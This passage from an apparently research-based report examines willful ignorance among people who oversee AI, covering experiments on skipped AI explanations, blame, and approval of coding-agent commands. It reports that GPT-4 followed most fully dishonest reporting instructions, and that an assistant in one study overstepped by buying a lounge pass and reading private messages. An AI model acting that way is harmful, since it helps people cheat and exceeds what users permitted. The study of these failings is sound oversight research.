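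Students and others from a German university's participant pool, by contrast, were willing to pay 38 cents on average to open the envelope with the possible donation, but much less than the $1.10 they would pay when the money was for themselves. In both countries, some participants also paid to avoid information that could only have earned them money. Serra-Garcia and Szech suggest that these participants may have made a mistake or disliked information in general, which presumably also explains why some people paid to avoid learning about the donation.

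For many people the wish not to know was also weak. When opening the envelope cost 10 cents, 18% of the American sample opened it, and when opening it earned them 10 cents, 55% did. In the German sample the share rose from 47% to 80%. The 20-cent difference changed the decisions of about a third of participants in each country. But 45% of the Americans still turned down 10 cents to open the envelope. Inattention is a poor explanation for their refusal, because they had just answered the same question at several other prices.

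These results show that willful ignorance is not only inattention, because people who give up money to avoid a fact must have noticed that it was available. They do not overturn Exley and Kessler's estimate of how much skipping in the standard game is willful, because most people in that game never face a price, and many may not have thought about the button.

Not everyone who chooses ignorance wants to be selfish. Grossman and Hua cite experiments in which a few people avoided learning the payoffs to commit themselves to being generous, so that they wouldn't be tempted to reconsider. They describe this kind of ignorance as rare and fragile.

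### Whether avoidance spreads

In Grossman and van der Weele's model, leaving information unread can be normal in one group and shameful in another. If people follow the example of those around them, one overseer's habit of not reading information could spread through a department.

Hua (2025), in *I Didn’t Know Either*, asked 1,020 American participants to predict how many people in an earlier experiment had revealed the payoffs. Hua then told some participants that 10%, 30% or 70% of an earlier group had stayed ignorant. All three figures were true, because they came from groups that had played under different conditions in two earlier experiments. Participants then played the game themselves. Those who had heard the 70% figure were 8 to 12 percentage points more likely to stay ignorant than those who had heard one of the lower figures.

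Participants who had expected ignorance to be common reacted most strongly, but only when the message sharply contradicted them. In this group were 217 people, who had predicted that at least half of the earlier group had stayed ignorant. Without any message, 63% of people with this expectation stayed ignorant themselves, compared with 22% of the rest. This gap doesn't show that the expectation caused the behaviour, because people may simply assume that others are like them. The messages are better evidence because Hua assigned them at random. Among people who had expected ignorance, hearing that only 10% had stayed ignorant reduced avoidance by about 20 percentage points relative to the other conditions. The 803 participants who had expected most people to look shifted slightly in the direction of the messages, though hearing that ignorance was common did not lead significantly more of them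 to stay ignorant.

Hua also tested whether people convince themselves that choosing not to look is common. Some participants knew from the start that they would make the decision themselves, while others thought at first that they were only predicting what someone else would do. The first group had a reason to exaggerate how common ignorance was, but the two groups' predictions were nearly the same. After playing, participants who had heard the 70% figure thought other people would find not looking more acceptable, but their own moral judgment of it did not change.

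Asking for predictions may have affected the results. Only 32% of participants who received no message stayed ignorant, compared with more than 60% in similar online samples. Hua suggests that the question made people think about what they ought to do. This would also have left less avoidance for the messages to change.

Messages about what people approve of had less effect in Serra-Garcia and Szech's envelope game. Before deciding, some participants read that over 70% of people considered it appropriate to open the envelope, while others read that over 70% considered it inappropriate to take the money without looking. When opening was free, 50% of the first group and 48% of the second opened it, compared with 44% of those who read neither message. The differences were not statistically significant. People may respond more to what others do than to what others say is right, but the two experiments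 differ in too many other ways to be sure.

In *Heads in the Sand*, Sonderegger, Tufano and Woo (2025) studied whether ignorance also spreads when people learn that others have chosen it. They put participants in groups and told them that everyone might have to listen to a series of distressing screams at the end of the session. Each person could find out at the start whether this would happen or wait until the end. The more group members found out early, the quieter the screams would be for everyone. Participants chose to wait 33% of the time when they heard that 80% of an earlier group had done so, and 24% of the time when they heard that 20% had.

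Sonderegger and colleagues attributed the effect to dread. When people expect others to stay ignorant, they expect louder screams if the news is bad, so bad news becomes harder to face. Participants who had heard the 80% figure expected to feel worse than those who hadn't if they learned that the screams were coming, but no different if they learned that they weren't. Simple conformity would not explain why only the expected reaction to bad news changed.

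The average increase combines two opposite reactions. About 40% of participants adjusted their decision to what the others did. Half of these became more willing to look when others were not looking, and the other half became less willing. Another 42% always chose to find out, and just under 9% never did. In the researchers' simulations, the mix of people had a large effect on the outcome. The simulations started with groups consisting only of people who copy avoidance, then replaced some of them with people who never look. When 10% never looked, the median share of avoiders in equilibrium was 22%, and when 20% never looked, it was 100%. In groups of people who look when others don't, the share never reached 100%.

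These participants were avoiding news about their own future, not about harm to a stranger, so their behaviour differs from the willful ignorance overseers might practise. Even so, a team whose jobs all depend on one AI system is in a somewhat similar position. The longer the system goes unexamined, the more damage any fault may have done, and the more reason each member has to dread finding it.

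### How an overseer's position differs

The harm in the standard game is mild, since a stranger who could have left with $5 still leaves with $1 more than they had before. The chooser also gives up only $1 by acting on the information. For the bank manager, the stakes are far higher on both sides. Customers may take out loans they can't repay, and postponing the launch may damage her career. The experiments don't show which of these would matter more to her.

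The chooser also knows nobody involved. An overseer probably doesn't know the people a faulty system would harm, but she knows the colleagues waiting for her approval. This imbalance, which the game leaves out, probably gives her a stronger motive to avoid bad news than the chooser has.

On the other hand, an overseer has more innocent reasons not to look than a player does. A player can read the game's information in seconds and get a complete answer, while an overseer may spend an afternoon on a test report and still be unsure. If most of the skipping in Exley and Kessler's studies had nothing to do with image, even though looking took a single click, effort and inattention could easily account for a larger share when looking takes hours.

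Choosers usually play once, whereas a reviewer may face the same decision hundreds of times. She can form a habit, and she may find out what happened after she didn't look. The closest evidence on repetition comes from Serra-Garcia and Szech, who invited their online participants back about a week later to answer questions about dairy farming for a small bonus. Participants who had avoided opening the envelope were more likely to skip a one-minute video on how farms treat cows and calves, although watching it would have helped them earn the bonus. Some people therefore seem to avoid unwelcome facts in more than one setting, but two decisions a week apart are weak evidence of how someone would behave over a year of reviewing.

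The game differs from oversight most in that nobody playing it has a duty to look. The instructions present looking as optional, and the chooser answers to no one afterwards. An overseer is employed to look. That duty may make an unread report harder for her to excuse, but it also makes a known fault harder to ignore, so it could make her more or less likely to look. Vu and Molho describe an experiment closer to her situation, in which people could avoid seeing unfairness that they would otherwise have had a responsibility to punish. Some did avoid it, but those who usually did so were inclined to punish when they had to watch.

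## Experiments on how people blame those who chose not to know

Choosers in the standard hidden-information game aren't accountable to anyone, so the game can't show whether ignorance protects them from other people's disapproval. *Does Willful Ignorance Deflect Punishment?* (Bartling, Engl and Weber, 2013) tested this by adding a third person who could punish the chooser.

### Punishment in the laboratory

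As in the original game, the chooser could decide with or without finding out how the recipient would fare. The third person then saw the chooser's decision and everyone's payoffs. When the outcome was unfair to the recipient, choosers who hadn't looked received less punishment than those who had looked and then imposed the same outcome. When the outcome wasn't unfair, choosers who hadn't looked received more punishment than those who had. Bartling and colleagues conclude that willful ignorance can deflect blame for an unfair outcome, but that people also punish the choice to stay ignorant, regardless of the outcome.

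Not looking therefore protects people from blame only in comparison with looking and going ahead anyway. The bank manager would be blamed less for launching without reading the report than for reading about a serious fault and launching anyway, but she would probably be blamed least if she read it and postponed the launch. Ignorance is most useful to someone who expects to launch whatever the report says.

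The punishment for not looking probably matters less in an organisation than it did in the laboratory. In the experiment, the third person judged choosers whether their gamble had turned out well or badly. Few employers ask whether a manager read the test report for a chatbot that works. If employers investigate only after harm, overseers who did not look get the leniency that Bartling and colleagues found and mostly escape the punishment for not looking.

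### Chief executives who left a study unread

An overseer who chose not to look may also hope to be mistaken for someone who never had the chance. *Father, don't forgive them, for they could have known what they're doing* (Kirfel, Bunk and colleagues, 2023) tested whether observers care about the difference. Online participants judged chief executives who had launched harmful products.

In one of the stories, Taylor runs a farming supplies company and must decide whether to launch a profitable fertilizer. The fertilizer contains a little-known enzyme that might kill bees, birds and rodents, and a new study shows that it does. Taylor has read a report summarising research on the enzyme. In the accidental-ignorance version, the report leaves out the new study. In the willful-ignorance version, it mentions the study but not the result, and Taylor decides not to look it up. Taylor knows about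 the harm in the other two versions, in one because the report gives the result and in the other because Taylor looks it up. In every version, Taylor approves the fertilizer and it harms wildlife.

The first experiment had 201 participants. Each read all four versions, each set in a different company, and rated how responsible the chief executive was from 0 to 10. The second experiment had 395 participants, who also read how likely the chief executive had thought the harm was. This likelihood was 100% for executives who knew and either 20% or 50% for those who didn't. The averages below follow from the regression coefficients that Kirfel and colleagues report.

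| Average responsibility rating (0–10) | Ignorant by accident | Ignorant by choice | Informed by the report | Looked it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 6.2 | 7.9 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Second experiment, beliefs stated | 7.6 | 8.5 | 9.2 | 9.1 |

Participants were more lenient towards executives who hadn't known, but only about half as lenient if the executive had chosen not to know. They evidently didn't share the view of some philosophers that ignorance always excuses the act itself, even if the person deserves blame for having become ignorant.

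One possible reason is that participants doubted that the executive was really ignorant. In the first experiment, they also rated how likely the executive had thought the harm was. They gave the willfully ignorant executive 4.0 and the accidentally ignorant one 2.4. Stating the executives' beliefs in the second experiment removed this difference, and the gap in responsibility ratings fell from 1.7 points to 0.9.

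Most of that fall came from harsher judgments of the accidentally ignorant, whose rating rose from 6.2 to 7.6. An executive who sees a 20% or 50% chance of killing wildlife and launches anyway looks reckless even if nobody showed them the study. Participants held executives who estimated a 20% chance about as responsible as those who estimated 50%. So an overseer who admits to even a modest suspicion may lose much of the benefit of not having known.

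The third experiment, with 194 participants, covered only ignorant executives, all of whom thought harm had a 50% chance. This time the story stated what they would have done if they had known. Participants held executives who would have launched anyway more responsible than those who would have cancelled. Among executives who would have launched anyway, the gap between willful and accidental ignorance was about 0.4 points. Among those who would have cancelled, it was about 1 point, much the same as in the second experiment. (One published coefficient lies outside its own interval, probably because of a misprint, so these figures use the middle of the interval.)

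Telling observers what the executive would have done therefore narrowed the gap only when the executive would have gone ahead. Ratings in that case were already around 9 out of 10, which left little room for a gap. The hypothetical decision also affected ratings more than the choice to stay ignorant did. Executives who avoided the study but would have cancelled averaged about 8.3, while those who were ignorant by accident but would have gone ahead averaged about 8.9.

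### What observers infer from an unread report

Observers of a real failure aren't told what somebody believed or what that person would have done had they known more. In 2018, Facebook's executives said they had not known that the firm Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained users' data, and Senator Richard Blumenthal called this "in effect willful blindness". *A framework for blaming willful ignorance* (Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2025) starts from this case and proposes that observers infer what the person knew, what they would have done and what they are like.

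The epistemic inference is about what the person knew. Someone who turns down an easy chance to learn something probably suspects the answer, and even children judge that a person who rejects easily available information must already have it. Observers need not think that the person knew the details. In research by Kirfel and Hannikainen that the framework paper reviews, willful ignorance counted against people who suspected they were involved in a crime, whether or not the suspicion was reasonable. If the rumour about the failed test made the bank manager suspicious, willful ignorance could count against the manager too.

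The counterfactual inference is about what the person would have done with the information. People usually look something up if the answer might change their decision, so observers conclude that someone who didn't look would have gone ahead anyway. In the second fertilizer experiment, participants rated the willfully ignorant executives as more likely to have launched even if they had been fully informed, by a little over half a point on the 0–10 scale.

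This inference is partly right, because people in the pooled hidden-information games who didn't ask for the information were less generous on average than those who did. But it is unfair to the people in Grossman and van der Weele's model who avoid the report because they know they would give in and postpone.

An innocent reason for not looking weakens the counterfactual inference. *The importance of epistemic intentions in ascription of responsibility* (Kovacevic, Bonalumi and Heintz, 2024) found that observers blamed willfully ignorant people less when the information was hard to get. The bank manager would therefore have a better excuse for not reading a two-hundred-page report than a two-page one, so an employer that wants its overseers to have fewer excuses has a reason to keep reports short.

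The personal inference is about motives and character. Kirfel and Hannikainen asked people to predict how defendants would divide some money. People expected willfully ignorant defendants to steal and unsuspecting ones to share equally. They also considered the willfully ignorant more antisocial than the unsuspecting, but less antisocial than defendants who had known.

Trying to find out counts in a person's favour even if the attempt fails. In one of their studies, Kovacevic and colleagues compared three people who caused harm: one who didn't want to know, one who wanted to but couldn't, and one who asked and got a wrong answer. Observers assigned less responsibility to those who had wanted to know, and the ratings closely followed how much the person seemed to care. An overseer could exploit this by asking for a report too late to receive it, unless observers also learn when she asked.

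Researchers do not yet know how much each inference contributes. In the third fertilizer experiment, a small gap remained even when the story specified both what the executive believed and what they would have decided. Inferences about character might explain the gap, or participants may have thought that a chief executive has a duty to find out. If the duty explains it, observers would probably judge overseers more harshly than these executives, because finding out is an overseer's job.

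### How responsible overseers feel

An overseer also judges herself, and she may feel less responsible if the system leaves her little to decide. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, analysed the answers of 274 people who had overseen a simulated delivery drone. Each watched ten 40-second flight videos. In every flight the drone got into difficulty, for example because of bad weather, and a sound signalled that the participant should take over. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six actions appeared. Participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

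An AI support system let one group of participants choose from all six actions. For the other participants, it greyed out some actions as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. The safe action was always available except on the last drone flight, when every action led to a crash, although some looked plausible. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone".

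Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly from each other. The restriction also affected how much people felt they had caused the crash and how well they felt they had understood or could have foreseen it. Based on the published test statistics, differences between the groups account for about 36% of the variation in people's ranked answers on responsibility, 21% on causation and 7% on knowledge. So the restriction seems to have given people the excuse that they couldn't have done otherwise more than the excuse that they couldn't have known.

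Participants with one available action could still refuse it, but did so in only 22 of 700 decisions. Faas and colleagues think they rarely refused because doing nothing could not have resolved the emergency.

Earlier crashes might also explain the difference in felt responsibility. People with a single action made better decisions on the first nine flights than the other three groups, which performed about equally well. Anyone with a choice had therefore probably crashed more drones by the time they answered the questions. If those crashes made people feel more responsible, the three groups with a choice would report similar levels of responsibility and the single-action group would report less, as they did.

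No participant could avoid the last crash, so those who could choose among several useless actions had no more real control over it than those who had only one. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to use such pseudo-choices to keep overseers feeling responsible, and argue that this kind of oversight should not satisfy rules such as the EU's AI Act.

No participant in the drone study chose to stay ignorant, but the results bear on willful ignorance because they suggest how much an overseer may feel she needs an excuse. A reviewer who can only click "approve" may feel so little responsibility for the outcome that she needs no excuse. According to the self-image theory, she would then have less reason to avoid the AI's explanation, but also less reason to open it.

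### When people can blame the machine

Drone overseers felt less responsible in some groups than in others, but participants held the developer about equally responsible in all four. Their ratings of the AI system's responsibility differed significantly only between the group with one action and the group with six. If overseers feel this way after a real accident, each person involved may think that somebody else should have prevented it.

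*Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), which studied reactions to harm caused by algorithms, found that people who blamed an AI system also blamed its developers more. This suggests that outside observers who blame the machine don't excuse the people behind it. Some participants accepted the idea of blaming machines and blamed them as much as humans. Others rejected the idea. A third group saw AI systems as subordinates of their developers and users, and blamed the systems moderately.

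This is reassuring, but some people may be more inclined to blame everyone involved. A better test would have observers judge the same harm with and without a machine between the person and the victim. The finding is also limited to blame of developers. A court or an employer might still punish an overseer less for approving an AI's mistake than for making the same mistake herself.

### How much protection ignorance gives

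In the first fertilizer experiment, executives who knew about the harm averaged 9.4 out of 10 for responsibility. Accidental ignorance lowered the rating by 3.2 points and chosen ignorance by 1.5. In the second experiment, which stated what the executives believed, the reductions were 1.6 and 0.6 points. Choosing not to know therefore lowered the rating a little under half as much as having no chance to know, and executives who chose ignorance still averaged about 8 or more. In the earlier blame example, the penalty for not looking would then be somewhat lower than the penalty for knowing. However, responsibility ratings don't translate directly into penalties, and a 1.5-point difference could determine whether someone keeps their job or have no effect at all.

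These figures apply to observers who know that the person could have looked. Bartling and colleagues' third parties could see this, and the fertilizer story included this fact. After a real failure, people may learn only that the bank manager didn't know about the fault. If they assume that nobody had told her about the report, they give her the full 3.2 points of leniency. If they think she is equally likely to have avoided the report, they would presumably rate her at about 7.1, halfway between the ratings for the two kinds of ignorance.

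A record of what reached her, and when, could therefore remove about half of her protection if somebody reads it. Observers can avoid unwelcome information too, as in the punishment experiment that Vu and Molho describe. A delivery record also gives observers less information than participants had in the fertilizer story, because it shows that the report arrived but not that she decided to leave it closed. Observers who treat delivery as proof of that decision will rate an overloaded manager as if she were willfully ignorant.

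## Experiments in which people could decline to examine an AI system

In the experiments described so far, people avoided facts about a stranger's payoff or an enzyme in a fertilizer. Alex Chan, an economist at Harvard Business School, has run the closest test of whether people also avoid facts about an AI system.

### Loan officers and an AI's explanation

Chan recruited people online to act as loan officers for a private American lender. Each saw the profiles of two real applicants, with details such as race, gender, employment status and income. An AI rated one applicant a low risk and the other a high risk. The lender would act on the answers of randomly selected participants, so a few decisions determined whether real people got $10,000.

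*Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), a plan registered in advance, set a target of 2,500 participants and excluded anyone who could not say what their answers might decide. Participants could approve loans to both applicants, or accept the AI's recommendation and approve only one. *Explanations on Mute*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of a December 2025 draft, instead describes one loan to allocate between the two applicants. Some participants received a fixed bonus of 50 cents. The others could earn a $1 bonus that depended on repayment, so they could lose money if they overrode the AI and the riskier borrower defaulted.

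Participants could ask for the AI's risk scores and, separately, for an explanation of them. The fullest explanations used SHAP, a common method of dividing a prediction among the facts that went into it. SHAP adds each fact to every possible combination of the other facts and averages the resulting changes in the prediction. Suppose an AI estimates an applicant's risk of default at 10% with no information about her, 16% given only her two years out of work, 12% given only her gender, and 20% given both. Her time out of work adds 6 points by itself and 8 when the AI already has her gender, so SHAP attributes 7 of the 10 extra points to it. Her gender adds 2 points by itself and 4 when the AI already has her time out of work, so SHAP attributes the other 3 to it. A loan officer who reads this learns that the applicant's gender counted against her, and has to decide whether to follow the score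 anyway.

About 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. Chan found that tying the bonus to repayment, instead of keeping it fixed, made participants more likely to ask for the scores but 8.8 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation. In a version that drew attention to checking the AI for fairness, the gap in skipping the explanation was about 10 points. The greater demand for scores is evidence against the idea that people with more money at stake were simply in a hurry.

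A bonus for repayment might still reduce interest in explanations for an innocent reason, since someone who wants the loan repaid may focus on the AI's prediction of repayment and see no point in reading how the AI produced it. To test for this, Chan replaced the applicants' race and gender with an arbitrary detail, whether their phone numbers were odd or even. The bonuses and the choice to read or skip an explanation stayed the same, but the explanation could no longer reveal discrimination. If the repayment bonus had merely made people less willing to do extra reading, those offered it would still have skipped the explanation more often than the other group. Instead, the gap between the two groups almost disappeared.

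An explanation involving phone numbers is probably duller than one involving race, but that should deter both groups about equally, and the test depends on the difference between them. The gap also faded when Chan presented the explanation as purely financial, so changing what people expected to find changed whether they looked. Chan divided the participants among several such versions, which makes the estimate of the gap in any one version imprecise.

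Most of the skipping had nothing to do with the bonus, since the published figures imply that roughly half of the people with a fixed bonus also skipped the explanation. On that basis, tying the bonus to repayment accounts for only about 15% of the skipping among people paid that way, near the bottom of the 14–34% that Exley and Kessler attributed to image concerns in their games. Willful ignorance could account for a larger share, because even someone with a fixed bonus may prefer not to face a choice between the lender's profit and fair treatment.

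Chan's main measure was whether people asked for the explanation, and some of those who asked may not have read it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) raises this problem for research on explanations generally. It asks how researchers could measure which parts people look at without making them aware of the measurement, and mentions eye-tracking as one possibility.

### What the explanation changed

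People have a reason to avoid an explanation only if reading it might change what they do or how they feel about it. When the explanation revealed that race and gender had raised the predicted risk, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to override the AI. Chan also reports this as a 40.6% increase, which implies that overrides rose from about 18% to about 26%. Participants don't seem to have lost confidence in the AI's accuracy, because the result held when Chan accounted for their forecasts of future performance.

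Even after reading about the bias, about three-quarters of participants followed the AI. Many may have felt uncomfortable, but reading the explanation did not oblige them to act on it. In this experiment, requiring every loan officer to read the explanations would have changed roughly one decision in fourteen.

Chan then let participants punish others who had made the selfish choice, by paying one cent for each dollar taken away. Under the registered plan, participants were to judge someone who knew that the AI took race into account, someone who didn't know, and someone who had chosen not to find out. Participants penalized people whose pay depended on repayment and who had accepted biased recommendations by 13.3% of their earnings. Penalties were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender had affected the recommendations.

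The published summary of this result does not give the comparison group for the 51% figure. If that group had no chance to find out about the bias, the result fits the fertilizer experiments, in which observers held executives more responsible for chosen than for accidental ignorance. If the group knew about the bias, leaving the explanation closed would be a worse defence than reading it and going ahead, which contradicts Bartling and colleagues' finding that not looking reduced the punishment for an unfair outcome.

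### Explanations that people undervalue

Chan's second experiment removed the conflict between fairness and profit. Participants had to predict whether a past borrower had repaid a loan, and could buy an explanation of the AI's rating. They stated the most they would pay for it. A price was then drawn at random, and they bought the explanation at that price only if it was no higher than their maximum, which made it in their interest to answer truthfully.

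In the Harvard Business School AI Institute's example, an AI rated a borrower a high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants stated what they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate, and again stated what they would pay.

The free information should have made the explanation more valuable. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the gap is the reason for half of all such ratings, and that a borrower with this rating has a 30% chance of repaying. Before participants learn about the certificate, the explanation is useless to them, because they should predict default whatever reason it gives, and they will be right 70% of the time.

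Now suppose they know about the certificate, and that a borrower whom the AI marked down only because of the gap has an 80% chance of repaying. Without the explanation, they can't tell whether to trust the rating. The average chance of repayment is 55%, so they should predict repayment, which will be correct 55% of the time. With the explanation, they can predict repayment if the gap was the reason and default if it wasn't, and they will be right 75% of the time.

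Participants instead offered 25.6% less after receiving the free information. Perhaps they felt they now understood the gap and had less need to hear about it. Offers rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan took participants through the reasoning step by step. That rise makes it unlikely that the drop came simply from answering the same question twice.

In an organisation, this mistake would mostly affect reviewers who have information about a case that the AI lacks, such as a nurse who knows why a patient missed three appointments. They stand to gain most from seeing the AI's reasons, because they can recognise when those reasons are wrong.

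### Giving a machine a vague order

An overseer can also instruct a system in a way that lets her avoid knowing what it does. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), using a common test of honesty. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and reported each result, earning as many cents as the number they reported. Some groups had a machine report the rolls for them, and these groups differed in how they told it what to do.

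| Who reported the rolls | What the participant specified | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Every number | 95% |
| A machine following rules | Which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | One of three sets of past reports, from honest to fully dishonest | About 50% |
| A machine with a goal | A point on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

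The research consisted of 13 experiments with more than 8,000 people. The figures in the table come from two of them, one in which participants in the machine groups had to delegate (597 people) and one in which they could choose whether to (801 people).

To cheat with the rule-based machine, a participant has to write down, for example, that it should report a 6 when the die shows a 2. She can hardly avoid noticing that this is a lie. With the dial, she can turn the setting a little towards profit without deciding which rolls the machine will misreport or by how much, and she can tell herself that she never ordered a lie. Köbis and colleagues call this plausible deniability. It resembles moral wiggle room, except that the participant creates the uncertainty herself by giving a less specific instruction.

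Participants probably had a fair idea of how their machines would behave. When Köbis and colleagues asked a separate group what a machine trained on each set of examples would do, the most common answers were correct. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of participants with the dial cheated fully. Someone who sets a machine to maximise profit can't have much doubt about the result. The dial may have helped these people more by sparing them from spelling out the lie than by hiding it.

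The dial also offered more ways to be dishonest. It had seven settings, and if only the one at the accuracy end counted as honest, people choosing at random would have been honest about 14% of the time, which is very close to the actual figure. But random choice can't explain why so many people cheated fully. The main results also held when Köbis and colleagues measured the size of the misreports instead of sorting people into categories.

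Other results make it less clear that people were seeking an excuse. Köbis and colleagues had expected more participants to delegate when the instructions could be vague, but about half delegated whichever method they had. They also had not expected honesty to fall so sharply with the rule-based machine, which offers little deniability. Some people evidently find it easier to lie through a machine even when they have to specify the lie. Participants' reports of their moral emotions showed no clear pattern.

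The form of the instructions seems to matter more than whether a machine or a person receives them. When 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, about the same share as with the rule-based machine. There was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked people to. In a similar experiment on tax, participants had human agents declare 85.0% of their income on average and AI agents 82.9%, a small but statistically significant difference.

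In the die-roll task, human agents carried out 42% of the fully dishonest instructions, while OpenAI's GPT-4 carried out 93%. When a subordinate refuses, it is hard for a manager to stay vague about what she wanted. Most of the AI models in these experiments, which date from 2023 and 2024, did not create that difficulty for managers.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about oversight. Participants were giving orders rather than checking somebody else's system, and they were not offered a file they could decline to open. A closer test would let people who had set the dial preview the machine's reports before submitting them, and count how many looked. The results still matter for overseers who also set a system's goals. If the bank manager tells the chatbot's developers to maximise loan applications, she may have a reason not to ask how the chatbot persuades people to apply. Köbis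 and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easier for people to claim they didn't know how a machine would interpret their instructions.

Some people knowingly choose dishonest agents. In a supplementary study by Köbis and colleagues, participants saw agents' past reports before choosing one, and they preferred dishonest agents. They were also more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Better information about the agents would have made it easier for these participants to find one that cheats.

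### Other checks that people could take or leave

Few other experiments have offered people a check on a machine and given them a motive to refuse it. *Do people willfully ignore decision support?*, by Momsen, Bachler and colleagues, came close. It used a computer-generated decision aid that could show people something unwelcome, though the aid did not test an AI. The 842 participants, mostly students, each chose which of ten customer orders to produce on a machine with limited capacity. The aid was hidden, but participants could reveal it for free with a click.

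In one experiment, the aid could show participants that they had chosen badly. Of those first offered it after choosing, 15% left it hidden, compared with 27% of those who had it from the start. If people wanted to protect their opinion of their own work, they should have been more reluctant to look after choosing, not less. This is mildly encouraging for reviewers who might have to reopen their own decisions, though a wrong answer in this puzzle caused no embarrassment and cost at most a few euros.

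In the other experiment, the choice also affected a second person's pay. One aid recommended the best orders for the participant, which would earn her €5.60 and the other person €0.40. A second aid favoured the other person and recommended orders that would earn each of them €3.20. Some participants saw the aid that favoured themselves and could reveal the other one. Of these 150 participants, 74 left it hidden.

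This resembles the hidden-information game, but the consequences differed. The other person earned about €1.24 on average in this group, slightly more than the €1.04 when participants saw both aids from the start. Leaving the aid hidden therefore doesn't seem to have given participants much of an excuse. Many may have had no use for a recommendation they didn't intend to follow.

A third group saw the aid that favoured the other person and could reveal the one that favoured themselves. Of these 119 people, 44 left it hidden, although it could have earned them more. On average, they made €2.31 and left the other person €1.94, while those who revealed it made €4.19 and left the other person €0.99. *Do People Willfully Ignore Decision Support?* suggests that some of them were avoiding the temptation to act selfishly. They may also have been generous already, or content with the aid they had.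 An approver who reads the safety report before letting anyone tell her how much revenue depends on the launch would protect her judgment in a similar way.

Many people skip checks even when they have nothing to feel guilty about. For *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six factual questions, such as which man-eating animal has killed the most people. A chatbot gave each participant three right and three wrong answers. Participants could look up anything, and a browser extension recorded the sites they visited. Some checked every answer and others checked none. Whether they checked depended mainly on prior attitudes, such as trust in chatbots, and not on the particular answer.

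These participants earned 10 pence for each question they answered, apparently even if they got it wrong, so they had little reason to make an effort. This limits how far the results apply to paid reviewers. The results still suggest that a reviewer who leaves a case unchecked may be someone who never checks anything, rather than someone avoiding a particular fact.

Yazan and colleagues gave half of the participants a warm chatbot and half a neutral one. When the chatbot was wrong, participants with the warm one agreed with it more often. Consulting a second AI was associated with more accurate answers, but an ordinary web search was not, so how people check also matters.

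*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) recorded whether people clicked on links to verify an AI's answers, and found that the level of detail in the AI's uncertainty display affected how often they did. With one display, people did less outside checking when the AI was right than when it was wrong, as an employer would want. With another, a participant said they hadn't checked because the AI seemed to have summarised all the key information.

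### Professionals, repeated work and safety faults

None of the participants in Chan's experiment were professional loan officers, who have a duty to examine the AI and far more than a dollar at stake. ASU News describes a field experiment with working loan officers, but it varied whether they were encouraged to question the AI, not what they stood to lose by examining it. A bank could test whether Chan's result holds for loan officers by randomly choosing whose bonuses depend on repayment and recording which explanations each officer opens.

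Repetition can turn not looking into a habit, but it could also weaken willful ignorance. If a loan officer opens one explanation and finds that the AI penalises women, she has learned something about every later case, so leaving the next explanation closed no longer gives her the same excuse. To keep that excuse, she has to avoid the first look as well. Chan's participants made one decision about one pair of applicants, so the experiment can't show which effect repetition would have.

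Discrimination is also an unusual fault. In Chan's experiment, the AI's recommendation remained the most profitable one even after the explanation exposed the bias, so a participant who cared only about money had nothing to gain from reading the explanation. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice may cost the bank far more than a delayed launch would, so its approver has a selfish reason to examine it, at least if she expects to still be in her job when the costs arrive.

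A safety fault can be much harder to act on than a biased loan decision. A participant who found bias could respond at once by approving a second loan. An approver who finds that a system sometimes ignores its instructions may have to postpone the launch for months without knowing whether anyone can fix it. If people avoid information because of what it would oblige them to do, they may want to avoid a safety test more strongly than anything Chan measured. An experiment could test this by giving people the same safety report and varying only how long a bad result would delay the launch.

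## How closely people review AI output in practice

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Many of these agents ask permission before they run a command that could change something, which makes the user a reviewer. While each loan officer in Chan's experiment made one decision, a programmer who works with a coding agent may make hundreds in a day, and the software can record every one.

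### Approving commands and rejecting plans

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of prompts asking permission for a single action but rejected 39% of the agent's plans for whole tasks. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate for prompts at 93% and attributed it to approval fatigue.

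Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex. But if only one prompt in a hundred should be refused, someone who reads every prompt carefully will also approve 99% of them.

The contrast with plans is more informative, but plans differ from commands in several ways. A user may reject a plan because she wants something else, and doing so gets her closer to the program she had in mind, while rejecting a command mostly delays the work. Plans are also easier to judge. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), plans and previews of file changes give users the most information, while the typical prompt shows one raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run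 whatever the script contains, which the prompt doesn't show.

People do refuse more often when they can understand the request. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve or block each action, described in plain language, blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required. They spent 142 seconds on all 18, or about eight seconds each, a rate at which a hundred prompts would take about 13 minutes.

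These participants had an easier job than a programmer does. More than a third of the requests went too far, so the participants soon had reason to be suspicious, and the session ended before they could get very tired. The 59.6% also depends on what counts as going too far. Thirty of the 34 allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome.

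### One dangerous command

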